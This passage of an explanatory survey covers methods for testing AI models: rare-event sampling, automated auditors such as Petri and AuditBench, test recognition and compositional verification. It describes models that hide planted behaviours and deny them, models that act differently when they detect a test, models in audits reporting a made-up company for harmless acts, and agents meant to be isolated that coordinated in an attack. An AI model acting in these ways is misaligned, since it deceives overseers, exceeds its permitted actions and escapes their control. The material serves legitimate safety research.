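Physicists have long had to study events that a simulation almost never produces, such as a liquid starting to freeze. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, applied their tools to an even smaller story model, TinyStories-8M. They asked how often it writes something very hard to read, as measured by

reading level = 4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

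A story with 4 characters per word and 8 words per sentence scores 1.4, which suits a child of about six. A score of 14 corresponds to a university student.

The sampler keeps one story and edits it repeatedly. It cuts the story at some point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours high scores. A number λ sets the strength of this preference. The rule multiplies each story's ordinary probability by a weight of e^(−λ × score), so at λ = −0.5 a story that scores 14 gets about 400 times the weight of one that scores 2. The sampler raises the strength in ten steps, moving gradually from ordinary stories to extreme ones. A standard formula then combines the samples from all ten strengths and removes the effect of the preference to give the model's ordinary distribution of scores.

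They compared this with 4.2 million ordinary stories, which took about the same number of generated tokens. The ordinary sample contained few or no stories in the tails, while the new method estimated probabilities there that were orders of magnitude smaller. Nobody knows the true rates in these far tails, so Dorman and colleagues checked the estimates for consistency. The uncertainty ranges were much narrower than with ordinary sampling. Doubling the number of steps usually changed an estimate only a little, though some tail estimates changed by nearly their whole size. They conclude that the tail estimates probably have the right order of magnitude.

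This is reasonable but weaker than a comparison with ground truth. If the model can write a kind of unreadable story that the sampler never finds, both checks could give good results even though the estimate is too low.

One of the hardest-to-read stories the method found was about an animal whose name began "Trurururu", in which the model repeated "ru" more than fifty times. The model gave such texts a fairly high probability, although no children's story looks like that. This suggests that repetition could serve as an easily computed warning sign, since a program can count repeated tokens while the model is still writing, whereas measuring the reading level requires whole sentences. The sampler needs only the model's replies, not its weights, so an outside tester could use it on a commercial model.

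### Automated auditors

Every estimate above starts from a behaviour that the tester can already define and score, but often the tester wants to find out which bad behaviours a model has. Companies used to have people look for them by chatting with the model, and now they increasingly use other language models.

Petri, an open-source tool Anthropic released in 2025, is a typical automated auditor. A person writes a short instruction, such as "check whether the model would cover up a mistake". An auditor model then invents a setting, plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. If a line of questioning finds nothing, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A third model reads the transcripts and scores them. In Anthropic's first tests, some models tried to report an invented company for harmless acts, such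 as dumping clean water into the ocean, which people would probably not have thought to test.

As with the searches for agents' failures, the share of Petri's conversations that end badly is not an estimate of how often a model behaves badly. The share can't be corrected with the weight p(x)/q(x) either, because nobody knows p(x), the probability that a real user would have the same conversation.

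It is also hard to know how much an auditor misses, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *AuditBench* by planting the faults themselves. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users too readily, opposing the regulation of AI, or being secretly loyal to a country. They planted the behaviours by training on either example conversations or invented documents that describe the model as having the behaviour. They then trained the models not to disclose the behaviour when asked directly.

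An investigator agent, a language model with a set of tools, examines each model and tries to identify its hidden behaviour. Because the researchers know the answer, they can change the agent's tools and see which ones help it succeed. Some tools only let the agent converse with the model, while others read or alter the model's internals, like the steering and activation readers of earlier sections.

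The agent did best with tools that only converse with the model being tested. The most effective of these had another language model write many varied prompts, then collected the replies. Tools that examine the model's internals could help, but they didn't work better. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents were easier to catch than those trained on conversations, and stronger training against confession made models harder to catch.

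Some tools that did well when the researchers tested them alone did not make the agent more successful. Unit tests of a network's parts have the same problem. Suppose a tool reads activations and, given the right prompt, produces a list of 20 words that includes the planted topic nine times out of ten. To benefit from it, the agent has to think of a suitable prompt, notice the one relevant word among the 20, and follow it up with a good question. If it manages each of these half the time, the tool leads to the answer in about one case in nine. Testing whether an internal tool is useful therefore requires measuring the whole investigation.

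It is less clear how strongly the result counts against looking inside models. A fault that researchers planted by training on many examples of it may appear in conversation more readily than one that arose by accident and shows up only in rare circumstances. Examining a model's internals should help most when no prompt in the investigation triggers the behaviour, because conversation can't reveal it then. On the other hand, these models had been trained to deny their behaviour, which should have favoured tools that don't rely on a model's own account of it. A benchmark in which the behaviour needed a rare trigger would compare conversational and internal tools more fairly.

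### When the model recognises the test

These methods assume that a model behaves the same way under test as in use, but models can often tell the two apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources came from tests or real use. Given one of each, the best model rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 5 give no reason to think that newer models are worse at this.

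Anthropic's experiments with suppressing test-related features suggest that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, but only modestly.

One way to make it harder for a model to recognise a test is to make the test more realistic. This is difficult for an automated auditor, because the companies it invents and the files it leaves conveniently unlocked are the kind of details that give a test away. Testers can start from real conversations instead, but privacy limits how many they can use, and serious misconduct will be as rare in those conversations as it is in ordinary use. Testers also commonly count how often a model writes that it suspects a test. A low count proves little, since training that discourages such remarks would lower it without changing anything else.

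Wu and Hilton suggest a different approach for a model that behaves well until it sees clear signs that it is in real use. Testers could define an input distribution wide enough to give some probability, however small, to any input the model might meet after release, and then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output under that distribution.

Suppose the model misbehaves whenever an input has a certain combination of signs, and one in ten million inputs from the wide distribution has it. A million ordinary tests would have only a 10% chance of including such an input. A method that can measure rates of one in ten million would detect the misbehaviour even if the testers didn't know which signs caused it. After release, every input might have the combination, and the model would then misbehave every time.

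This requires a very strict definition of catastrophe, because across so many strange inputs a harmless model will produce almost any short output by accident. It also requires an estimation method that works without finding the triggering input, since a search is most likely to fail on a model that hides its behaviour well. The two candidate methods are recombined activations and adaptive sampling. So far, researchers have tried them only on sequences of independent tokens, in models with at most four layers, to estimate the probability that a particular token is the model's top prediction.

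## Do tests of the parts say anything about the whole?

Suppose a tester has split a network into parts and found that each one does what its description says. The tester can conclude that the whole network is sound only if the tested parts make up the whole network, the tester knows how they interact, and the test inputs cover everything each part will receive in use.

Each of these conditions can fail. In Saha and colleagues' motion and colour networks, both tasks also depended on something outside the two modules. Both units of the brake controller pass their unit tests, but the car can still drive into an obstacle because of how the last step compares their outputs. A broken h2 would pass any test on recorded drives where every obstacle is near.

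### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Researchers who prove programs correct have worked on this problem for more than four decades. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they write a contract for each part, under which the part's outputs must satisfy a guarantee whenever its inputs satisfy an assumption. They then show that the guarantees of some parts imply the assumptions of others.

Suppose a car has a camera that estimates the distance to an obstacle, and a controller that receives this estimate, e, and the speed, v. The car should brake whenever 2v − d exceeds 1, where d is the true distance. To allow for errors in the estimate, the engineers use a cautious controller that brakes whenever 2v − e exceeds −1. The proof has two steps:

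1. Assume that e is never more than 2 metres from d. If 2v − d exceeds 1, then 2v − e exceeds 1 − 2 = −1, so the car brakes. This step involves only the controller.
2. Show that the camera's error never exceeds 2 metres. This step involves only the camera.

In the usual notation, ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that any system containing M has property P if it satisfies assumption A. The rule is then

⟨A⟩ controller ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ camera ⟨A⟩ together give ⟨true⟩ controller with camera ⟨P⟩

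where "true" means that nothing is assumed. The caution has a price, because the car sometimes brakes up to 4 metres earlier than it needs to.

If fog raises the camera's error to 5 metres, the proof no longer applies. At 18 metres and 10 metres per second, 2v − d is 2, so the car should brake. But if the camera reports 23 metres, 2v − e is −3 and the car drives on. The controller still meets its contract, and only a test of the camera in fog would reveal the problem.

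Contracts are also not enough if the interface between parts doesn't preserve the meaning the contracts depend on, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines with learned parts, points out. Suppose the camera measures distance from the windscreen, but the controller's designers meant distance from the front bumper, 2 metres further forward. The camera can be accurate to within 2 metres by its own definition and still be 4 metres out by the controller's. Engineers can find such a mismatch by comparing the documentation for the two parts, but the layers of a trained network have none.

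If nobody can prove a contract, a tester can estimate how often it holds. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for systems with learned parts, defines this as the probability that a run satisfies "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee". A run therefore counts as a success whenever the assumption is false. If the camera were wrong by more than 2 metres in 30% of drives, the controller would still satisfy its contract in every drive, so its score means little without the camera's score.

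If the controller breaks its contract in 0.1% of drives and the camera in 1%, the whole system fails in at most 1.1%. This upper limit holds even when the failures have a common cause, but it grows quickly with the number of parts. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposed language model uses about 205 pieces per token. If each piece departed from its description on 0.1% of tokens, the tester could guarantee only that at least 79.5% of tokens had no such departures.

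### Proofs about systems with a neural component

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed assume-guarantee reasoning for vehicles and robots that contain neural networks, and described finding suitable assumptions as the main challenge. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues computed the assumption automatically in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023).

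The case study was an experimental system that keeps an aeroplane near the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network takes a camera image and estimates how far the plane is from the line and how far its heading is off. A conventional controller then steers. The plane must never be more than 8 metres from the line or turned more than 35 degrees away from it.

They first checked the controller while assuming perfect estimates, which finds faults in the controller itself. The same check would have exposed the brake controller's fault. Then they allowed the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong and worked backwards from every unsafe state to find which sequences of estimates keep the plane safe. The result is the weakest assumption, meaning that the system is safe if and only if the network satisfies it.

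This assumption was much smaller than the model of the controller and plane it came from. With positions divided into three ranges, the model had 99 states and the assumption had 7. With 101 ranges, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds. The assumption also gave requirements for single images that are less strict than always being correct. For one combination of position and heading, the network can report any of three combinations, two of them wrong, without endangering the plane.

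Păsăreanu and colleagues couldn't complete the second step of the proof, which was to show that the network satisfies the assumption. They call this infeasible because the network is complex and nobody can model the camera and the light precisely. Instead, they use the assumption as an alarm that checks the network's estimates while the plane is moving. This version has to be stricter, since the alarm doesn't know the plane's true position. When they modelled the network's errors using 11,108 images, the plane with the alarm never entered an unsafe state. But for both versions of the network they tried, the chance of the alarm going off approached 1 as the runs got longer. The remaining difficulty is therefore deciding what the plane should do when the alarm goes off.

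For small networks, researchers can complete both steps. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, studied a car that a neural network steers along a straight road in a crosswind. They split the proof as

ψ(N) and, for every f, ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f)))

N is the network, S is the ordinary software around it, W is a model of the road and wind, and Φ means that the car never leaves the road. ψ is a requirement on the network alone. The network receives the current sensor reading of the car's position, x₀, and the previous one, x₁, and outputs a change in sideways velocity. If both readings are within 3.25 units of the centre, ψ requires the output to be within 1.25 of x₁ − 2x₀. For example, if the reading has moved from 0.5 to 1, the output must be between −2.75 and −0.25, which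 pushes the car back towards the centre.

An automatic solver checks that the network satisfies ψ, and a theorem prover (software that checks each step of a mathematical proof) handles the rest of the proof. The result holds for all future time, as long as the wind never shifts by more than 1 per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. It also covers every network that satisfies ψ, so engineers who retrain the network only have to repeat the solver's check.

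Daggitt and colleagues applied the same method to a simulated medical device that chooses drug doses, and proved that the drug's concentration never exceeds a safe limit. The network had five inputs and two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. They trained it on the specification to show that some network could satisfy the specification. The theorem prover accepts the solver's answer without checking it, though they expect future solvers to produce proofs that the prover can check.

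These proofs treat the network as a single part. Daggitt and colleagues write that it "admits no semantically meaningful decomposition", which researchers who split networks into pieces would dispute. Their method would not gain much from one, because the requirement on this network is short and complete. Nobody has a comparable requirement for a chatbot, so a tester has more reason to look inside one.

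### Proofs that cut through a network

Assume-guarantee reasoning can also be applied to pieces of a single network, and the pieces don't need to have recognizable functions. In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025) split networks between layers. For a network split in two, they prove that inputs in the chosen range lead to activations in some intermediate range, and that activations in that range lead to acceptable outputs.

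For the brake controller, suppose the obstacle is between 20 and 40 metres away and the speed is at most 10 metres per second. The first half of the network then gives h1 = 0 and h2 between 10 and 30. The second half brakes only if h1 exceeds 1 + h2, which is impossible in those ranges, so the controller drives on in all these cases. The second half of the proof uses only the ranges of h1 and h2, not the distance or speed.

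The intermediate ranges are hard to choose. At exactly 20 metres per second, with obstacles between 20 and 30 metres away, h1 and h2 both range from 10 to 20. The ranges allow both to be 20 at once, which would require an obstacle to be 20 and 30 metres away at the same time. Such impossible combinations can make a true claim unprovable. To narrow the ranges, the method starts with wide ones that a standard verifier has proved. It then searches to estimate how far the activations reach, guesses a range between the two, and checks the guess with the verifier. If the verifier can't confirm it, the method widens the guess by the amount the proof fell short.

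*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* reports results on 140 claims about seven networks, for example that no small change to an image's pixels will change its classification. The best standalone verifier proved 14 of them. The compositional method proved 95, or 45 without the step that adjusts the ranges, and it proved 13 of 20 claims about a network with 110 layers. It does better mainly because verifying the entire network at once takes more memory than a graphics card has. When the method fails, it returns "unknown", which doesn't mean that the claim is false.

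Here the tests of the parts do establish something about the whole, because the subnetworks make up the entire network, each one's output is exactly the next one's input, and the ranges cover everything that can pass between them for the chosen inputs. But the largest of these networks has about 700,000 parameters, and a model with eight billion is more than 10,000 times larger. Each claim also covers only small changes to one image. To test a language model this way, someone would first need to express a claim like "the model doesn't deceive the user" as a condition on numbers.

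### Combining explanations of single inputs

Explanations of a language model usually start with single inputs: on this text, the model used these pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues want to combine such explanations into an account of the whole model. Suppose the model needs the set of pieces S₁ on input x₁ and the set S₂ on input x₂. The explanations combine if the model built from both sets gives nearly the same output as the original on both inputs:

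f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁) and f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₂)

On x₁, the pieces that belong only to S₂ are supposed to be unimportant, but they are now switched on while other unimportant pieces stay off. A test that removes every unimportant piece at once does not cover this mixed state. The explanations are guaranteed to combine only if the unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination.

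The row split of the brake controller passes. At 8 metres and 6 metres per second the controller needs only P1, and at 30 metres and 20 metres per second it needs P1 and P2. With both pieces on, the braking scores are 3 and −11, as in the original.

A small version of Bushnaq and colleagues' lookup table would have one made-up component per drive. K1 multiplies the speed by 0.5, which gives the correct score of 3 in the first drive. K2 multiplies the speed by −0.55, which gives the correct −11 in the second. With both switched on, the scores are −0.3 and −1, so the first car no longer brakes. A tester could collect a thousand such components, each correct on its own drive, and still know nothing about how the controller works.

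A tester can check any one pair of explanations by running it. But a thousand explanations contain 499,500 pairs, and far more groups of three or more, so in practice the tester relies on a general guarantee. A long enough search for harmful removals can break Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition, and they don't know whether it is robust enough to provide that guarantee.

Their test is stricter than necessary in one respect, and they would settle for robustness to removals someone might actually carry out. If two pieces belong to a single mechanism, the search can remove one and keep the other, although nobody using the decomposition would do that.

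This is a reasonable standard for someone editing a model, because they choose the edits and can check the result. It works less well for a tester certifying a model against unusual inputs, because the tester doesn't choose which inputs arrive. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that circuits nearly idle on an input still take part in the computation, and that a description without them is only mostly faithful. They expect the gap to matter only in very rare cases, which are the ones a tester looking for edge cases cares about most.

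Combining the pieces would not explain how they interact. Bushnaq and colleagues use gradients to trace how the pieces influence one another, but gradients can understate an influence, for example when an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token.

### Does covering more neurons find more faults?

Software engineers check whether their tests have run every line of a program, because tests can't expose a bug in a line they never run. Pei and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in 2017 in a tool called DeepXplore. Their measure, neuron coverage, is the fraction of neurons whose activation exceeds some threshold on at least one test input.

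A single drive can give the brake controller full coverage without revealing any fault. At 11 metres and 8 metres per second, h1 is 5 and h2 is 1, so both units are active, and the car correctly brakes.

Later measures are more demanding. Ma and colleagues' DeepGauge (2018) divides the range of each neuron's activations into sections and counts how many the tests reach. For the brake controller, tests with near obstacles at every speed could reach every section of h1, and tests with a parked car at every distance could reach every section of h2. The controller makes the right choice in all these tests. Its fault appears only when h1 and h2 are both large, so testing the full range of each unit separately can miss it.

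Counting combinations of neurons would help, but there are too many. One layer of Llama-7B contains about 60 million pairs. In 2019, Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed measuring how much a test input's activations differ from those in training, which they call "surprise", and choosing tests that cover many levels of it. This favours unfamiliar inputs, but the network does not always get those wrong.

DeepXplore found thousands of errors in image classifiers and other networks. But it searched for inputs on which similar networks disagreed while also raising coverage, so its success doesn't show that coverage was responsible. In 2019, Li and colleagues looked at natural inputs and found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of its inputs that the network misclassified. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues deliberately increased coverage while generating test images. The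 test sets with higher coverage exposed fewer faults, their images looked less natural, and the network's predictions for them were spread less evenly across classes.

Coverage is more useful for finding neurons that no test has activated, which could do anything, than for confirming descriptions of the others. A neuron may still have the wrong description after many tests have activated it. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the people holding them. Photographs of people holding fish would repeatedly activate such a "fish detector", and each would seem to confirm the label.

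### Many small effects

Some sceptics of detailed audits point out that most parts of a neural network have many weak connections to other parts, and that the network's performance depends on them. They expect researchers to explain the few large flows of information but miss the layers of smaller corrections on top of them. If they are right, an audit can find some bad behaviour, especially the most obvious kind, but can't rule out the rest.

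The four-layer language model supports this, since much of what it learned sits in pieces that count as unimportant.

Whether small effects matter depends on how they add up. Suppose a thousand unlisted pieces each change the score of some action by 0.01. If their signs are random, the total is typically about 0.3, which rarely changes a decision. If they all have the same sign, the total is 10. Testing may never include an input on which the effects line up, but someone trying to make the model fail would look for one.

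A tester can treat everything unlisted as one more part and give it a contract, for example that its total effect on the score never exceeds 1. The tester then doesn't need to know what each small piece does. Verifiers of small networks do this when they calculate ranges, but for a large language model a tester can only estimate the total effect from samples. McGrath and colleagues found that later layers compensate for missing ones, so removing the unlisted part to measure its effect also changes what the listed parts do.

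Another reply is that developers could first make an argument for why their system is safe, then inspect only the internal details on which the argument depends. Checking that a model has no access to some stored knowledge requires examining far fewer parts than explaining everything it does. The sceptics themselves recommend this kind of limited inspection.

They have also been too pessimistic about some experiments. They expected swapping two concepts inside a network to be brittle, with information leaking around the change. When Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the numpy and pandas completions, they found hardly any such side effects, though swapping concepts like honesty and flattery could go very differently.

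### Several explanations for the same network

A second objection is that more than one explanation can pass the same test. In 2025 Méloux and colleagues listed the candidate explanations of very small networks that compute logical functions. They found that several circuits could reproduce one network's behaviour, that a single circuit could have several interpretations, and that more than one algorithm could match the network's internals under intervention. If this happens in networks small enough for the candidates to be listed, the first explanation to pass in a larger network may not be the only one.

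The brake controller has at least two exact explanations. One is that h1 measures danger, h2 measures remoteness, and the car brakes if h1 exceeds h2 by more than 1. The other is that the car brakes for obstacles within 10 metres if 2v − d exceeds 1, and for farther ones if v exceeds d − 4.5. Both give the same predictions for every possible drive, so someone who only wants to predict when the car brakes can use either.

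The two explanations differ when someone intervenes on the network. If a tester sets h2 to zero, the first explanation predicts that the fault disappears, and it does. The second doesn't include h2, so it makes no prediction. Interventions therefore rule out explanations that tests on inputs can't distinguish, which is a major reason for requiring robustness to removals in any combination. Even this requirement doesn't fully determine the explanation, since Bushnaq and colleagues' pieces varied between runs of the decomposition.

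Having several explanations that fit the tests is dangerous only if they give different predictions for other inputs that matter to the tester. For example, the rule "the car brakes whenever 2v − d exceeds 1" fits every drive with a near obstacle but is wrong when the obstacle is 30 metres away. A tester with two candidate explanations can at least look for an input where their predictions differ and try it next.

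An explanation isn't more likely to be right because it seems natural. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. People would add and carry, but the transformer used a method based on Fourier transforms, which express numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this only afterwards.

### Behaviour that depends on the environment

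The most general objection is that no analysis of a network, however complete, can predict what an agent will do in the world. It is based on the idea of computational irreducibility, which is that the only way to learn the future state of some systems is to let them run. The Earth's orbit is not such a system, since astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every day in between. Some ecologists think that ecosystems are irreducible because each change alters the conditions for the next. Sceptics argue that a capable AI agent and its surroundings probably are too, and that the best way to predict what the agent will do is to run it in exactly the environment where it will work.

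This objection would apply to testing the whole agent as much as to testing its parts. No test takes place in exactly the environment where the agent will later be used, because that environment includes people who have not yet reacted to the agent. If accepted in full, the objection is a reason to limit what an agent can do and to monitor it, which is roughly what the sceptics conclude.

The argument that AI agents are irreducible applies more to exact predictions than to safety properties. In Daggitt and colleagues' example, nobody can predict a car's path because nobody knows how the wind will shift. They still proved that the car never leaves the road, because the proof needs only a limit on the wind. The sceptics accept that coarse models can make reliable predictions of limited scope, and this is one of them. Their argument also rests on an analogy with biology, which makes it plausible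 but doesn't prove it.

The crosswind proof requires a model of the world, and it uses a simple one with a straight road, a wind with a known limit and a sensor with a known error. No comparable model exists for the world of an agent that reads web pages and exchanges messages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation had communicated with one another and joined in an attack. A tester examining one of those agents, whole or in parts, would have seen none of this unless they had thought to supply the other agents' messages.

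Agents can be given contracts, but these tend to be circular. Suppose agent 1 behaves well as long as agent 2's messages are harmless, and agent 2 behaves well as long as agent 1's are. Both contracts still hold if both agents behave badly from the start, because neither assumption is then true. Verifiers avoid this circularity by reasoning forward in time. If each message is harmless whenever all earlier ones were, no message can be the first harmful one, so all of them are harmless. To use this argument, the tester needs to show that each agent sends only harmless messages after any harmless history, and to list every channel through which the agents can reach each other.
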